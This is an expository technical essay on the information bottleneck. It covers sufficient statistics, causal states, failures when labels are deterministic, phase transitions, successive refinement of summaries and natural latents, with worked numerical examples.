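If the summary records each of the eight inputs exactly, averaging sends x₁ to its own class half the time and to the class of x₂ the other half. The rate falls from 3 bits to 2, while the relevance stays at 0.405 bits. More can be discarded in Armstrong's example, where the input consists of one useful bit and d irrelevant ones, and Y is a noisy copy of the useful bit. With d = 20, there are about two million inputs but only two values of Z, and copying the irrelevant bits into the summary adds 20 bits to the rate without increasing the relevance.

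The bottleneck curves for X and Z are identical because averaging turns any encoder for X into an encoder for Z that is at least as good, and any encoder for Z becomes an encoder for X by applying φ first. An optimal encoder at a finite β must have I(X;T|Z) = 0, since otherwise averaging would improve it. An encoder whose objective is within δ bits of the minimum retains at most δ bits of detail beyond Z. Armstrong credits Harremoës and Tishby with sketching the equality of the curves in 2007, for finite alphabets and inputs that split into a relevant and an irrelevant part.

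The theorem also covers the two normal draws. If μ has a standard normal distribution and each draw adds noise of variance 1, the Gaussian solution of Chechik and colleagues applies. The average of the draws enters the summary once β exceeds 1.5. The difference between the draws has the same variance whether or not μ is known, so it does not enter at any finite β. At every finite β above 1.5, the best summary is the average plus noise, and the noise shrinks as β grows. The bottleneck thus identifies the average as the minimal sufficient statistic, which comparing infinite rates could not do.

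Someone who knows Z can run the algorithm on the table p(z,y) instead of p(x,y), and the amount of computation per iteration then depends only on the number of values of Z and Y. The reduction also holds for deterministic encoders and short blocks. For Y with finitely many values, Armstrong considers codes that map a block of n inputs to one of L messages, from which a decoder predicts the targets under logarithmic loss. For any such code, there is another with the same n and L that uses only the values of Z and does at least as well. For each block of Z values, it sends the message with the lowest expected loss. The original code might send different messages for different input blocks that share the same Z values, but their average loss can't be lower than that of the best message.

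These equalities require Z to be exactly sufficient, and Armstrong leaves approximate sufficiency to future work. This matters because a tiny change in the probabilities can make Z as detailed as X, as when we added 0.001 to p(Y=1|x) for one member of each pair. The theorem then saves nothing. The bottleneck is less sensitive to such changes.

### Sufficiency only in the limit

An optimal encoder keeps no detail beyond Z, but it may lose some of Z. The encoder equation multiplies p(t) by a power of 2, which is positive unless the divergence is infinite. If all the divergences are finite, every input therefore has some chance of going to every class in use. But a sufficient summary never puts two inputs with different predictions in the same class. So when the divergences are finite, no optimal encoder at a finite β is exactly sufficient unless X and Y are independent.

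The divergences are all finite when every outcome has positive probability given every input, as in the eight-input example. Exact sufficiency at a finite β requires that, for any two distinct predictions, each gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the other. This condition holds when the input fully determines the target, but it rarely holds for noisy data.

How close does a large β come? Since Z is one of the summaries that the bottleneck could choose, the optimal T must score at least as well:

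I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≤ H(Z) − β I(X;Y).

Rearranging gives

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) ≤ [H(Z) − I(X;T)] / β.

The loss is therefore at most H(Z)/β, which goes to zero as β grows if H(Z) is finite. When X and Y have finitely many values, any limit of the optimal encoders is sufficient and has a rate of at most H(Z). The least-rate theorem then implies that any such limit is the minimal sufficient statistic, apart from harmless randomness such as a choice between two interchangeable classes. This justifies the limit claim, which Shamir and colleagues describe as easy to see.

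For the eight inputs with four classes, iterating the equations at β = 100 gives an encoder that sends x₁ and x₂ to their own class with probability 0.969. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the class for x₃ and x₄, whose predictions are similar. The rate is 1.85 bits instead of 2, and the loss is about 0.001 bits, so the summary keeps 99.7% of the relevant information. At β = 400, the chance of sending x₁ to the wrong class is below one in a million, but it stays above zero at any finite β. Tishby and colleagues allowed for this in 1999 when they wrote that sufficient statistics make it possible to preserve "almost all" the relevant information at a finite β.

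The same softness keeps the bottleneck summary at a moderate β nearly unchanged when the probabilities change slightly, whereas the exact statistic changes abruptly. After the change of 0.001, the encoder at β = 100 still sends x₁ and x₂ to the same class with probabilities of about 0.97, which differ by only about 0.002. It does not give them separate classes until β reaches the hundreds of thousands.

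### Causal states

Physicists arrived at the same construction while studying structure in random processes. The goal of their theory, computational mechanics, is to find the least one must remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same distribution over futures of every length. Assigning each past to its causal state is the map φ, with the past as X and the future as Y. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic for the future and that no other set of states is both minimal and sufficient.

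*What Is a Macrostate* describes causal states as the coarsest fully predictive partition of pasts. The entropy of these states, called the statistical complexity, is the amount of memory optimal prediction requires. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* adds that sufficient states support the best prediction strategy under any reasonable loss function, so choosing logarithmic loss does not worsen prediction under other losses as long as the states are exact.

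In their 2000 note, Shalizi and Crutchfield apply the idea to a system whose output depends only on its current input, and find that its causal states are the bottleneck's classes in the large-β limit. They doubt whether the iterative algorithm is still valid in that limit. It may stop at a poor solution, but that does not affect what the best solution is. They also point out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had used essentially the same grouping in his work on scientific explanation, calling it the "statistical relevance basis".

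*Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) adapts the bottleneck's algorithm to approximate causal states, with the past as the input and the future as the target. Large β recovers the causal states, and lowering β gives simpler models that predict slightly less well.

A small example shows how much memory such an approximation can save. Suppose a process emits zeros and ones, and the probability that the next symbol is 1 depends on the last two symbols: 0.9 after 11, 0.8 after 01, 0.2 after 10 and 0.1 after 00. There are infinitely many possible pasts but only four causal states, one for each pair of last symbols. In the long run, the process spends 4/9 of its time in each of the states 11 and 00 and 1/18 in each of the other two, so its statistical complexity is 1.50 bits. The past contains 0.509 bits of information about the future. A model that remembers only the last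 symbol needs 1 bit of memory instead of 1.50 and loses only 0.006 of the 0.509 bits.

Whether to accept this trade depends on β. The last-symbol model scores better on the deterministic bottleneck's objective when β is below about 82, and the four causal states score better above that. Shalizi and Crutchfield object that the value of β, and the fixed exchange rate of 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of memory, are ad hoc. They recommend the bottleneck for practical lossy compression and causal states for describing the structure of a natural process. Their objection is fair against any single value of β, because nothing about the process makes 82 special. It has less force against the whole curve, which includes every exchange rate. Anyone who estimates causal states from data must also choose how close two estimated distributions must be to count as equal.

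## What goes wrong when the input fully determines the target?

Considering the whole curve instead of a single β helps only if different values of β lead to different summaries. In most labelled datasets they don't, because the label is a function of the input, Y = f(X). In MNIST, for example, each image has one label. The same holds for nearly any classification dataset in which each input appears once. Annotators might disagree about a badly written 7, but the dataset has only one label for it.

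Kolchinsky and colleagues identify three problems with using the bottleneck when the input fully determines the target. Varying β cannot trace the curve, trivial summaries are optimal at every point on the curve, and the layers of an accurate classifier cannot strictly trade prediction for compression. The first two problems follow directly from the curve's shape.

### A straight line and a corner

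When Y is a function of X, H(Y|X) = 0 and so I(X;Y) = H(Y). Relevance can exceed neither the rate nor H(Y), so no summary with rate r has a relevance above the smaller of the two. A very simple summary reaches this limit. For r up to H(Y), toss a biased coin that has nothing to do with X, report the label with probability r/H(Y), and otherwise report a blank. The label carries H(Y) bits about the input and the same H(Y) bits about the target, while the blank carries none about either, so the rate and the relevance both equal r. For larger r, it is enough to report the label every time. The curve is therefore

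F(r) = min{r, H(Y)}.

The ten digits in MNIST are about equally common, so H(Y) is about 3.32 bits. The curve rises with slope one from the origin to a corner at 3.32 bits, then stays flat. A summary that identified each of the 60,000 training images would have a rate of 15.9 bits and no more relevance than the label alone.

This curve is unusually easy to find. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, list it among a handful of cases where the curve is known exactly. They prove that computing the curve for an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Approximating it to within an error that shrinks slightly faster than one over the number of inputs is also NP-hard.

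The trouble comes when we try to move along the curve by changing β. Since the rate is at least the relevance,

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y).

If β is below 1, the right-hand side is never negative, and a constant summary achieves the minimum of zero. If β is above 1, the right-hand side is lowest when the relevance is as large as possible, and reporting the full label achieves that minimum, (1 − β) H(Y). At β = 1 every summary on the slanted line scores exactly zero, so they all tie. (Armstrong derives the same result by replacing X with a sufficient statistic, which here is the label itself.)

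For MNIST, the best summary has a rate of 0 bits at β = 0.99 and 3.32 bits at β = 1.01. Someone who wants a 2-bit summary can't get one by choosing β, because the only value that allows it, β = 1, also allows every other rate up to 3.32 bits. Still, the method returns the minimal sufficient statistic exactly at every β above 1, whereas with noisy targets it usually does so only as β goes to infinity.

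### Many summaries tie at each rate

The second problem is worse for anyone who hopes to use the curve as a model of abstraction. Because Y is a function of X, the rate splits into two parts:

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

A summary is on the slanted line exactly when the last term is zero, which means that T depends on the image only through its label. The summary that is sometimes blank meets this condition at every rate. Kolchinsky and colleagues call such solutions uninteresting. This summary is always either blank or the full label, so it never merges similar digits or captures a feature that several digits share.

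Any function of the label has a rate equal to its relevance, so more interesting summaries are on the line too, but the objective doesn't favor them. Suppose the ten digits are equally likely and we want a 1-bit summary. We could separate odd digits from even ones, or 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. There are 126 ways to split ten digits into two groups of five, and each has a rate and a relevance of 1 bit. So does a summary that reports the exact digit about 30% of the time and a blank otherwise. With pictures of animals and vehicles, separating the animals from the vehicles would score no better than an arbitrary split of the classes into groups of the same sizes.

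The deterministic bottleneck solves only part of this problem. It penalises H(T) instead of the rate, so the randomness from the coin toss now counts towards the penalty. But all 126 even splits still tie, because they have the same entropy and the same relevance.

### Layers of an accurate classifier

The third problem concerns a proposal that treats the successive layers of a neural network classifier as points on the bottleneck curve, with deeper layers trading some relevance for a lower rate. If the classifier is accurate and the input determines the label, deeper layers can lose almost no relevance.

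Fano's inequality makes this precise. If someone can guess Y from T with error probability e, and there are k possible labels, then

H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(k − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. A network computes its final guess from its last hidden layer, which it computes from the layer before, and so on back to the first. The guess is therefore available from every layer, and the bound applies to all of them. For an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 1.38%, like the ordinary network that Alemi and colleagues used for comparison, the bound is 0.15 bits. Every hidden layer must keep at least 3.17 of the 3.32 bits about the digit.

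The layers may still differ greatly in rate. A first layer might keep almost everything about the image and a last layer little besides the digit, but both lie on the flat part of the curve, where compression loses no information about the digit.

With a noisy target, equally accurate layers can differ in relevance. In the eight-input example, a layer that recorded only the predicted label would allow a correct guess 85% of the time, as would a layer that recorded all four predictions, but the label-only layer would lose the information about how confident to be. When the input fully determines the label, recording only the label doesn't lose this information, because every prediction is certain.

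### Squaring the rate

Kolchinsky and colleagues repair the first problem by squaring the rate. In the convention used here, their objective is to minimise

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y).

The original objective's lines of equal value are straight, so at β = 1 one of them coincides with a straight stretch of the curve. The squared objective's lines of equal value are parabolas that bend upwards, and such a parabola touches a concave curve at only one point, even where the curve is straight.

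On the slanted line, relevance equals the rate r, so the objective is r² − βr, which is smallest at r = β/2. For example, β = 4 gives a 2-bit summary of the digits. Raising β from 0 to 6.64 moves the solution steadily from the origin to the corner, where it stays for all larger β.

*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) shows that squaring is one of many functions that work. Any increasing, strictly convex function u of the rate recovers the rising part of the curve, and the optimal rate satisfies u′(r) = β × (slope of the curve at r). In practice, if u is nearly straight, the original problem almost returns, and if u bends very sharply, many values of β lead to nearly the same rate.

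Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated the three problems on MNIST with a neural network trained on the usual classification loss plus an estimate of the rate. They added noise to the layer that serves as T so that its rate is finite. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues adapted this method and tested a squared and an exponential penalty on the same digits. Both penalties produced summaries along the slanted line, close to the predicted rates. The rates didn't match exactly because the network optimises only a bound on the objective, and gradient descent may not find the best solution.

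The relevance also changed in steps as β varied, although the theory predicts a smooth change. The steps matched the number of clusters the images formed in the bottleneck layer. At the highest relevance, the images formed ten clusters, one for each digit, and at lower levels they formed fewer. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues have no proof of why this happens. A plausible explanation is that the network merges whole digits more readily than it learns to report a digit at random. Merging two digits lowers the rate from 3.32 to 3.12 bits in one jump.

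The squared objective doesn't ensure that these clusters are the graded abstractions that the original objective failed to give. It depends only on rate and relevance, so it has the same value for two groupings that match on both. If the network merges 4 with 9 and not with 0, the reason must lie in its architecture and training, since the objective is the same for either merger. The squared objective lets the user choose how much information about the label to keep, but not which information.

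A very steep penalty can also hide what the objective is doing. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues target a chosen rate r* with u(r) = exp(200(r − r*)), which is almost zero below r* and enormous above it. With r* = 2 bits, this gave MNIST summaries of about 2 bits over a range of β. With r* = 16 bits, it gave summaries of close to 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted into six types. Identifying one of six types takes at most 2.6 bits, so an exact optimum would have kept no more than that. The penalty below 16 bits was too small to make the network discard the rest.

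### What kind of uncertainty helps?

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that all three problems approximately persist when Y is nearly a function of X, as with slightly noisy labels. Suppose that each of ten equally likely digits has the wrong label 1% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine. By Fano's inequality, the whole curve is then within 0.113 bits of the curve for perfect labels.

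The abrupt jump in β survives as well. Let f(X) now be the true digit. For β above 1, any summary has an objective of at least −(β − 1) I(T;Y), while reporting the true digit gives −(β − 1) I(f(X);Y) + H(f(X)|Y). The best summary must do at least as well as the digit, so

I(T;Y) ≥ I(f(X);Y) − H(f(X)|Y)/(β − 1).

Here I(f(X);Y) is 3.21 bits and H(f(X)|Y) is 0.113 bits. An empty summary stops being optimal before β reaches 1.04, and by β = 2 the best summary keeps at least 3.09 of the 3.21 bits available. For the eight inputs, whose labels are much noisier, the best summary is empty until β = 2, and its rate then rises gradually as β grows.

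Adding noise to the target doesn't always solve the problem. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, consider a target that equals the input with probability 1 − δ and is otherwise an erasure mark. The curve is then a straight line with slope 1 − δ. The same happens if annotators skip 30% of the images at random and label the rest perfectly. Every summary's relevance falls by 30%, so summaries that tied before still tie, and the jump moves from β = 1 to β = 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Every image's target is now uncertain, but the uncertainty gives no information about which images are similar.

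Uncertainty in the labels helps when it makes the predictions for some pairs of inputs overlap more than those for other pairs. Suppose dogs, wolves, cars and lorries are four equally common kinds of image. In one dataset the labels are certain. In another, annotators label 20% of dogs as wolves and 20% of wolves as dogs, confuse cars and lorries at the same rate, and never confuse animals with vehicles. Three summaries with a rate of 1 bit compare as follows.

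| Summary of the image | Relevance with certain labels (bits) | Relevance with confused labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Exact kind half the time, otherwise a blank | 1 | 0.639 |
| Dog or car, against wolf or lorry | 1 | 0.278 |

The three summaries are equally good when the labels are certain. When the labels are confused, the natural grouping is clearly the best, and it minimises the original objective for every β between 1 and about 2.8. At higher β, the best summary begins to distinguish dogs from wolves and cars from lorries.

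Part of the earlier problem remains in the second dataset. Asoodeh and Calmon note that a curve can run along the line "relevance = rate" exactly when X and Y share a common function, meaning something that one can work out with certainty from either of them. Here that function is whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. It carries 1 bit, so the curve is straight up to 1 bit and bends only where the labels are uncertain. Below 1 bit, β again fails to select a summary.

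A graded abstraction from the bottleneck therefore needs real uncertainty in Y given X, and ordinary labels often discard it. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) compare hard labels, which give only the closest class, with soft labels, which give a distribution over classes. For example, a soft label for an animal might give the highest probability to dog and smaller probabilities to wolf and coyote. If Y is drawn from that distribution, merging dogs with wolves loses less information about Y than merging dogs with lorries. Soft labels cost more to collect, and Sucholutsky and colleagues assume in their cost analysis that a soft label over k classes costs about k times as much as a hard label.

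Annotators may also give either the probability of each class or its closeness to the image. Only the probability describes uncertainty about the true label. An annotator may be certain that a picture shows a dog and still rate it as close to a wolf. Treating that rating as a probability makes the bottleneck group dogs with wolves, because it changes the target from what the animal is to what it resembles.

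## Does the curve contain distinct levels, and do they nest?

When the target has the right kind of uncertainty, the curve bends and each value of β gives a different summary. Everyday concepts don't seem to vary so smoothly. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) describes John Wentworth's claim that most minds, human or artificial, draw their abstractions from a "roughly discrete" set. In the paper's example, a mind could track a rotating gear's speed, its temperature or a weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights would give a continuous family of abstractions. According to the claim, minds use speed and temperature and ignore the mixtures. Wentworth allows some ambiguity at the boundaries between abstractions, but not enough for neighbouring ones to blend together. The paper also mentions Charlie Steiner's speculation that there may be too many very similar natural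 abstractions for them to be useful.

The bottleneck has an optimal summary at every rate in a continuous range, but the number of classes in a summary can only change in whole steps. Tishby and colleagues noted in 1999 that solutions with different numbers of classes separate at critical values of β, and they called the result a "hierarchy of relevant quantizations". The solutions resemble a set of distinct abstractions only if the summary changes little between the steps, and they form a hierarchy only if the coarser summaries can also be computed from the finer ones.

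### When a second class appears

At small β, the best summary puts every input in one class. To find out when this stops being optimal, split that class into two almost identical ones, a and b:

p(a|x) = ½[1 + εh(x)] and p(b|x) = ½[1 − εh(x)].

Here ε is a small number and h is any function of the input with mean zero. Given y, class a has probability ½(1 + ε E[h(X)|y]), where E[h(X)|y] is the average of h over inputs with that target value. Expanding the logarithms to second order in ε gives

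I(X;T) ≈ (ε²/2 ln 2) Var h(X) and I(T;Y) ≈ (ε²/2 ln 2) Var E[h(X)|Y].

The one-class summary has an objective of zero, so the split improves on it when β is larger than Var h(X) / Var E[h(X)|Y]. For a given h, the function of Y that correlates best with h(X) is E[h(X)|Y], and their squared correlation is the reciprocal of this ratio. The smallest value of the ratio over all h is therefore 1/ρ², where ρ is the maximal correlation between X and Y, the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. The one-class summary thus becomes unstable at β = 1/ρ².

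If Y is binary, ρ² is the variance of p(Y=1|X) divided by the variance of Y. In the eight-input example, the four predictions differ from their average of 0.5 by 0.4 or 0.3, so their variance is (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125. The variance of Y is 0.25, so ρ² = 1/2 and the first split comes at β = 2. When the input fully determines the target, ρ = 1 and the test gives the jump at β = 1. For normal variables, it gives the threshold 1/(1 − λ) found by Chechik and colleagues.

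The test only considers new classes that start out almost identical. A new class could also start out very rare but clearly different from the others. If its inputs have distribution r(x), then each unit of probability it receives adds about D(r(x)‖p(x)) bits to the rate and D(r(y)‖p(y)) bits to the relevance, so adding the class improves the objective once β exceeds the ratio of added rate to added relevance. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the smallest such ratio is the exact threshold, that it equals one over the slope of the curve at the origin, and that it is never above 1/ρ². For the eight inputs, the exact threshold is also 2.

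### How long two classes last

*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) extends the local test to later splits by applying it within each existing class, with ρ measured among the inputs assigned to that class. The class with the highest ρ becomes unstable first.

In the eight-input example at β = 4, the inputs in class a have ρ² ≈ 0.056, so the class would become unstable at β ≈ 18. But as β rises, the class loses its few inputs from the other side, which raises the threshold. Once the class contains only x₁ to x₄, its predictions are 0.9 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.0025, and the variance of Y within it is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The ratio is 0.0196, which puts the second split at β ≈ 51. The exact threshold is slightly lower, about 50.3, because adding a rare class with a prediction of about 0.865 improves the objective before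 the old class becomes unstable. Class b splits at the same point by symmetry, so the summary goes from two classes to four.

For any β between 10 and 50, the summary is practically the predicted label. The rate stays within 0.001 bits of 1, and every input goes to the expected class with a probability above 0.9999. After the split, the rate climbs quickly and is above 1.99 bits by β = 200, where the summary is practically the minimal sufficient statistic.

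So the example has two stable levels, even though the curve has no gaps. An optimal 1.5-bit summary still exists, but only a narrow range of β leads to it. The levels are discrete in the sense that many values of β lead to the same few summaries.

Whether the curve contains distinct levels depends on the data. The predictions 0.9 and 0.8 are close together and far from 0.2 and 0.1. If we space the four predictions evenly, at 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1, the first split comes at β ≈ 2.8 and the second at about 7. At the second split, the encoder still sends inputs from the two middle pairs to the less suitable class about 11% of the time, and the rate has reached only about 0.73 bits, so the summary never settles into two clear classes. The bottleneck can therefore reveal discrete levels only where the target's probabilities form clusters.

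Wu and Fischer conjecture that a classification problem with k labels has at most k − 1 transitions, each of which separates one or more labels from the rest. If we count every β at which the best summary gains classes as a transition, the eight inputs are a counterexample, because Y has two values, which allows at most one transition, and there are two such points. The second split separates confident predictions from less confident ones with the same label.

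### Thresholds in trained networks

These thresholds also appear in neural networks trained on a variational version of the objective. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart after flipping 20% of the labels. Below β = 3.25 the networks guessed at random, and above it their accuracy rose sharply. For two equally common digits, ρ = 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the predicted threshold is 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. The same calculation explains why the best summary of the confused animal and vehicle labels began to separate dogs from wolves at about 2.8. Limited capacity may account for some of the gap between 2.8 and 3.25. Networks with 128 units per hidden layer started learning at a higher β than networks with 512, which makes sense because a network that can't separate two classes treats them as if they overlapped.

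Wu and colleagues report thresholds of around 500 for very noisy labels, which would correspond to flipping about 48% of the labels. Someone who tried only values of β up to 100 would wrongly conclude that the images contain no information about the labels. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the predicted and observed thresholds were both about 1.048 with 20% label noise.

Wu and colleagues call the inputs that a network separates first the conspicuous subset. This is a large group of typical inputs that are confidently predicted to have a label that is rare elsewhere. On the full set of handwritten digits, the function h they trained picked out clearly written 1s.

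The evidence for later transitions is weaker. Wu and Fischer gave four digits different amounts of label noise, and the networks learned them in order from the least noisy to the noisiest. Two of the three predicted thresholds were close to where the networks learned a new digit, but they learned the noisiest digit earlier than predicted. On CIFAR10, the method predicted nine transitions. Several matched visible jumps in training, but the method seemed to miss some of the later jumps, perhaps because the networks optimise only a bound on the true objective.

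### Slow quantities come first

All the thresholds above hold for one fixed Y, but Wentworth's claim is about many minds, which may have different targets. A result from physics suggests why those minds might still track the same things.

*Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) takes X to be the present state of a system and Y its state some time later. The transfer operator turns the distribution over present states into the distribution over later ones. Its eigenfunctions, or modes, are patterns that each decay at their own rate. If the dynamics are Markovian (the future depends on the past only through the present state), then under strong compression the best summary depends on the state only through the slowest of the modes that decay. In numerical examples, as compression weakened, the summary came to depend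 on the next modes in turn at further transitions.

The local test shows why, at least for a reversible process, one that has the same statistics when run backwards. In such a process, the function of the present that correlates best with the future is the slowest mode. If this mode decays over a time τ and we predict Δt ahead, then ρ = exp(−Δt/τ), so the mode enters the summary at β = exp(2Δt/τ).

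Suppose a gear's temperature and speed fluctuate independently, as normal variables whose correlations with their own past decay over 100 seconds and 10 seconds. To predict both quantities 10 seconds ahead, the summary includes temperature once β exceeds 1.22 and speed once it exceeds 7.39. For predictions a minute ahead, the thresholds are 3.3 and about 163,000. Temperature comes first in both cases, and the optimal summary always records the two quantities separately rather than as a mixture. Two minds that plan over different horizons would thus start with the same abstraction, as Wentworth's claim requires. The list of quantities grows in discrete steps, but the precision with which the summary records each one increases smoothly with β, without the long pause at 1 bit in the eight-input example.

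The agreement also depends on both minds wanting to predict the whole future state. A mind that wanted to predict only the future value of temperature plus speed would do best to track a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend on how far ahead it predicts. If the two quantities decayed equally fast, every mixture of them would be an equally good one-number summary. Slow modes support the claim that the levels are discrete when decay times are well separated and minds have broad interests, which is probably common but not guaranteed.

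Schmitt and colleagues also applied the method where their theorem's assumptions may not hold. It extracted a measure of how synchronised a cyanobacteria colony was from microscope videos, and found interpretable variables in satellite films of the atmosphere. So the method can be useful without a clean separation of timescales, though we can't tell from these cases whether other methods of abstraction would yield the same variables.

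### Computing a coarse summary from a finer one

Successive refinement holds between two summaries on the curve, a coarse T₁ and a finer T₂ with a higher rate, if T₁ can be computed from T₂ alone, perhaps with added randomness. This means that some joint distribution of the two has I(X;T₁|T₂) = 0. Equivalently, one could store T₁ first and later add just enough information to reach T₂, without wasting any of the original bits.

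Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, prove that this is always possible in three cases:

- **X and Y are jointly normal.** Adding noise to the finer summary recovers the coarser one.
- **Y is a function of X.** The summary that is sometimes blank can be blanked more often to get a lower rate.
- **X and Y both have two values.** The proof covers any pair of rates.

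In the second case, some optimal summaries nest and others don't. For ten equally likely digits, the 1-bit summary "odd or even" and the 2.32-bit summary that groups the digits as 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 are both on the curve. They don't nest, because knowing which pair a digit is in gives no information about whether it is odd.

Charvin and colleagues also give a geometric test. Each class t has a distribution p(x|t) over the inputs, which we can draw as a point. If T₁ can be computed from T₂, every point of T₁ is a weighted average of the points of T₂, so it lies within the shape those points span. The converse holds under a mild condition. If T₂ has only two classes, this shape is a line segment, so the points of T₁ must lie on it.

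The eight-input example fails this test. At β = 4, the two-class encoder sends x₁ to class a slightly more often than x₃, but at β = 50 it sends both to class a with near certainty. The finer summary therefore loses the distinction between x₁ and x₃, and no processing can recover it. The coarser summary contains about 0.003 bits that the finer one lacks. The four-class summary at β = 100 does distinguish x₁ from x₃, and the two-class summary at β = 4 can be computed from it exactly.

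Charvin and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly generated problems with three inputs and three target values. Successive refinement usually failed while the finer summary had only two classes, because the points moved along a curve as the rate rose. Adding a third class turned the segment between the two points into a triangle, which often contained the earlier points, either immediately or after the rate rose further. In some problems, refinement still failed after the third class appeared.

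They measure how badly it fails by the unique information, which is the smallest possible I(X;T₁|T₂) over all joint distributions consistent with the two summaries. The highest unique information in a problem was typically around 1% of the total information in both summaries and never above 5.4%, including in problems with up to 20 inputs. The unique information often fell sharply when the finer summary gained a class. They therefore suggest that a system that learns in stages should stop at well-chosen checkpoints near these splits. Their problems were small and random, so it is unclear whether the unique information would be as low for images or text.

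### What failure means for a hierarchy

Charvin and colleagues use a theorem of David Blackwell and others to show that if the coarser summary T₁ can be computed from the finer summary T₂, then T₂ is at least as useful for every decision that depends on X, whatever the rewards and however common each input is. If it can't, T₁ is better for some task. In the eight-input example, suppose someone knows that the input is x₁ or x₃, with equal chances, and must guess which. The summary at β = 50 doesn't help them, but the one at β = 4 lets them guess correctly 50.6% of the time. This advantage is too small to justify giving up the idea of a hierarchy, but it shows that a "finer" summary on the curve, meaning one with more bits, may not preserve every distinction a coarser one makes.

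Hard summaries can fail to nest by much more. Suppose six equally likely inputs have values of p(Y=1|x) evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.55. Under Strouse and Schwab's deterministic objective, the best summary is two groups of three until β reaches about 1,200, and then three groups of two. The boundary between the two large groups splits the middle pair, so the three-group summary doesn't determine which large group an input from that pair belongs to. The coarser summary therefore contains a third of a bit that the finer one lacks, or 17% of the information in the two together. Anyone who wants a strict tree of categories would have to require nesting explicitly and accept that some levels will lie below the best attainable trade-off.

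Nesting can fail completely if the levels have different targets. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) gives an example in which the input consists of two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. One level must predict X₁ and the next must predict X₂. An optimal summary for the first target contains nothing about X₂, so it is useless to the next level. To serve both targets, the first level has to carry information about X₂ that is irrelevant to its own target. A mind with several purposes may therefore need several hierarchies, even if the summaries for each target nest perfectly.

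## How do theories of abstraction use error thresholds?

If minds with different purposes can build different hierarchies, which of their concepts would still translate? *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies this question for two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who both observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but each explains those predictions with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the agent's own model, such as temperature. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can compute hers, whichever latent he uses.

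She can't have that guarantee if Bob's latent can be anything. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that each agent's latent explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. They also assume that the agents divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between observables X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent given Λ, meaning I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. For example, the unknown bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips. A latent is redundant, or a "redund", if each observable alone determines it, meaning H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour, which any small patch of a photograph of the bike reveals. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

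Each condition is easy to meet by itself, since X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a constant is always redundant. Meeting both is hard because redundancy requires a function of X₁ that always equals some function of X₂, and mediation then requires that X₁ and X₂ share no further information once that function is known. The images of animals and vehicles with confused labels don't meet both conditions, because an image and its label still share 0.278 bits once we know whether the image shows an animal or a vehicle.

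An exact natural latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and is a function of each, so it is a sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂ and of X₂ for X₁. The theorem below implies that it is minimal in both directions. However, a minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂ is a natural latent only if X₂ also determines it.

### The mediator determines the redund

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell allow each condition to fail by up to ε bits. They measure the failure of mediation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and p(λ)p(x₁|λ)p(x₂|λ), which equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ). They measure the failure of redundancy by the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ).

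Their central theorem concerns two latents, a mediator Λ and a redund Λ′. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Λ. Both observables contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too. The approximate version takes only a few lines to prove. First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ according to whether X₁ would remove it:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ,X₁) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ).

The first term on the right is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty. For the second term, put X₂ alongside Λ′, which can only increase the information:

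I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

The last term here is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Putting the pieces together gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy).

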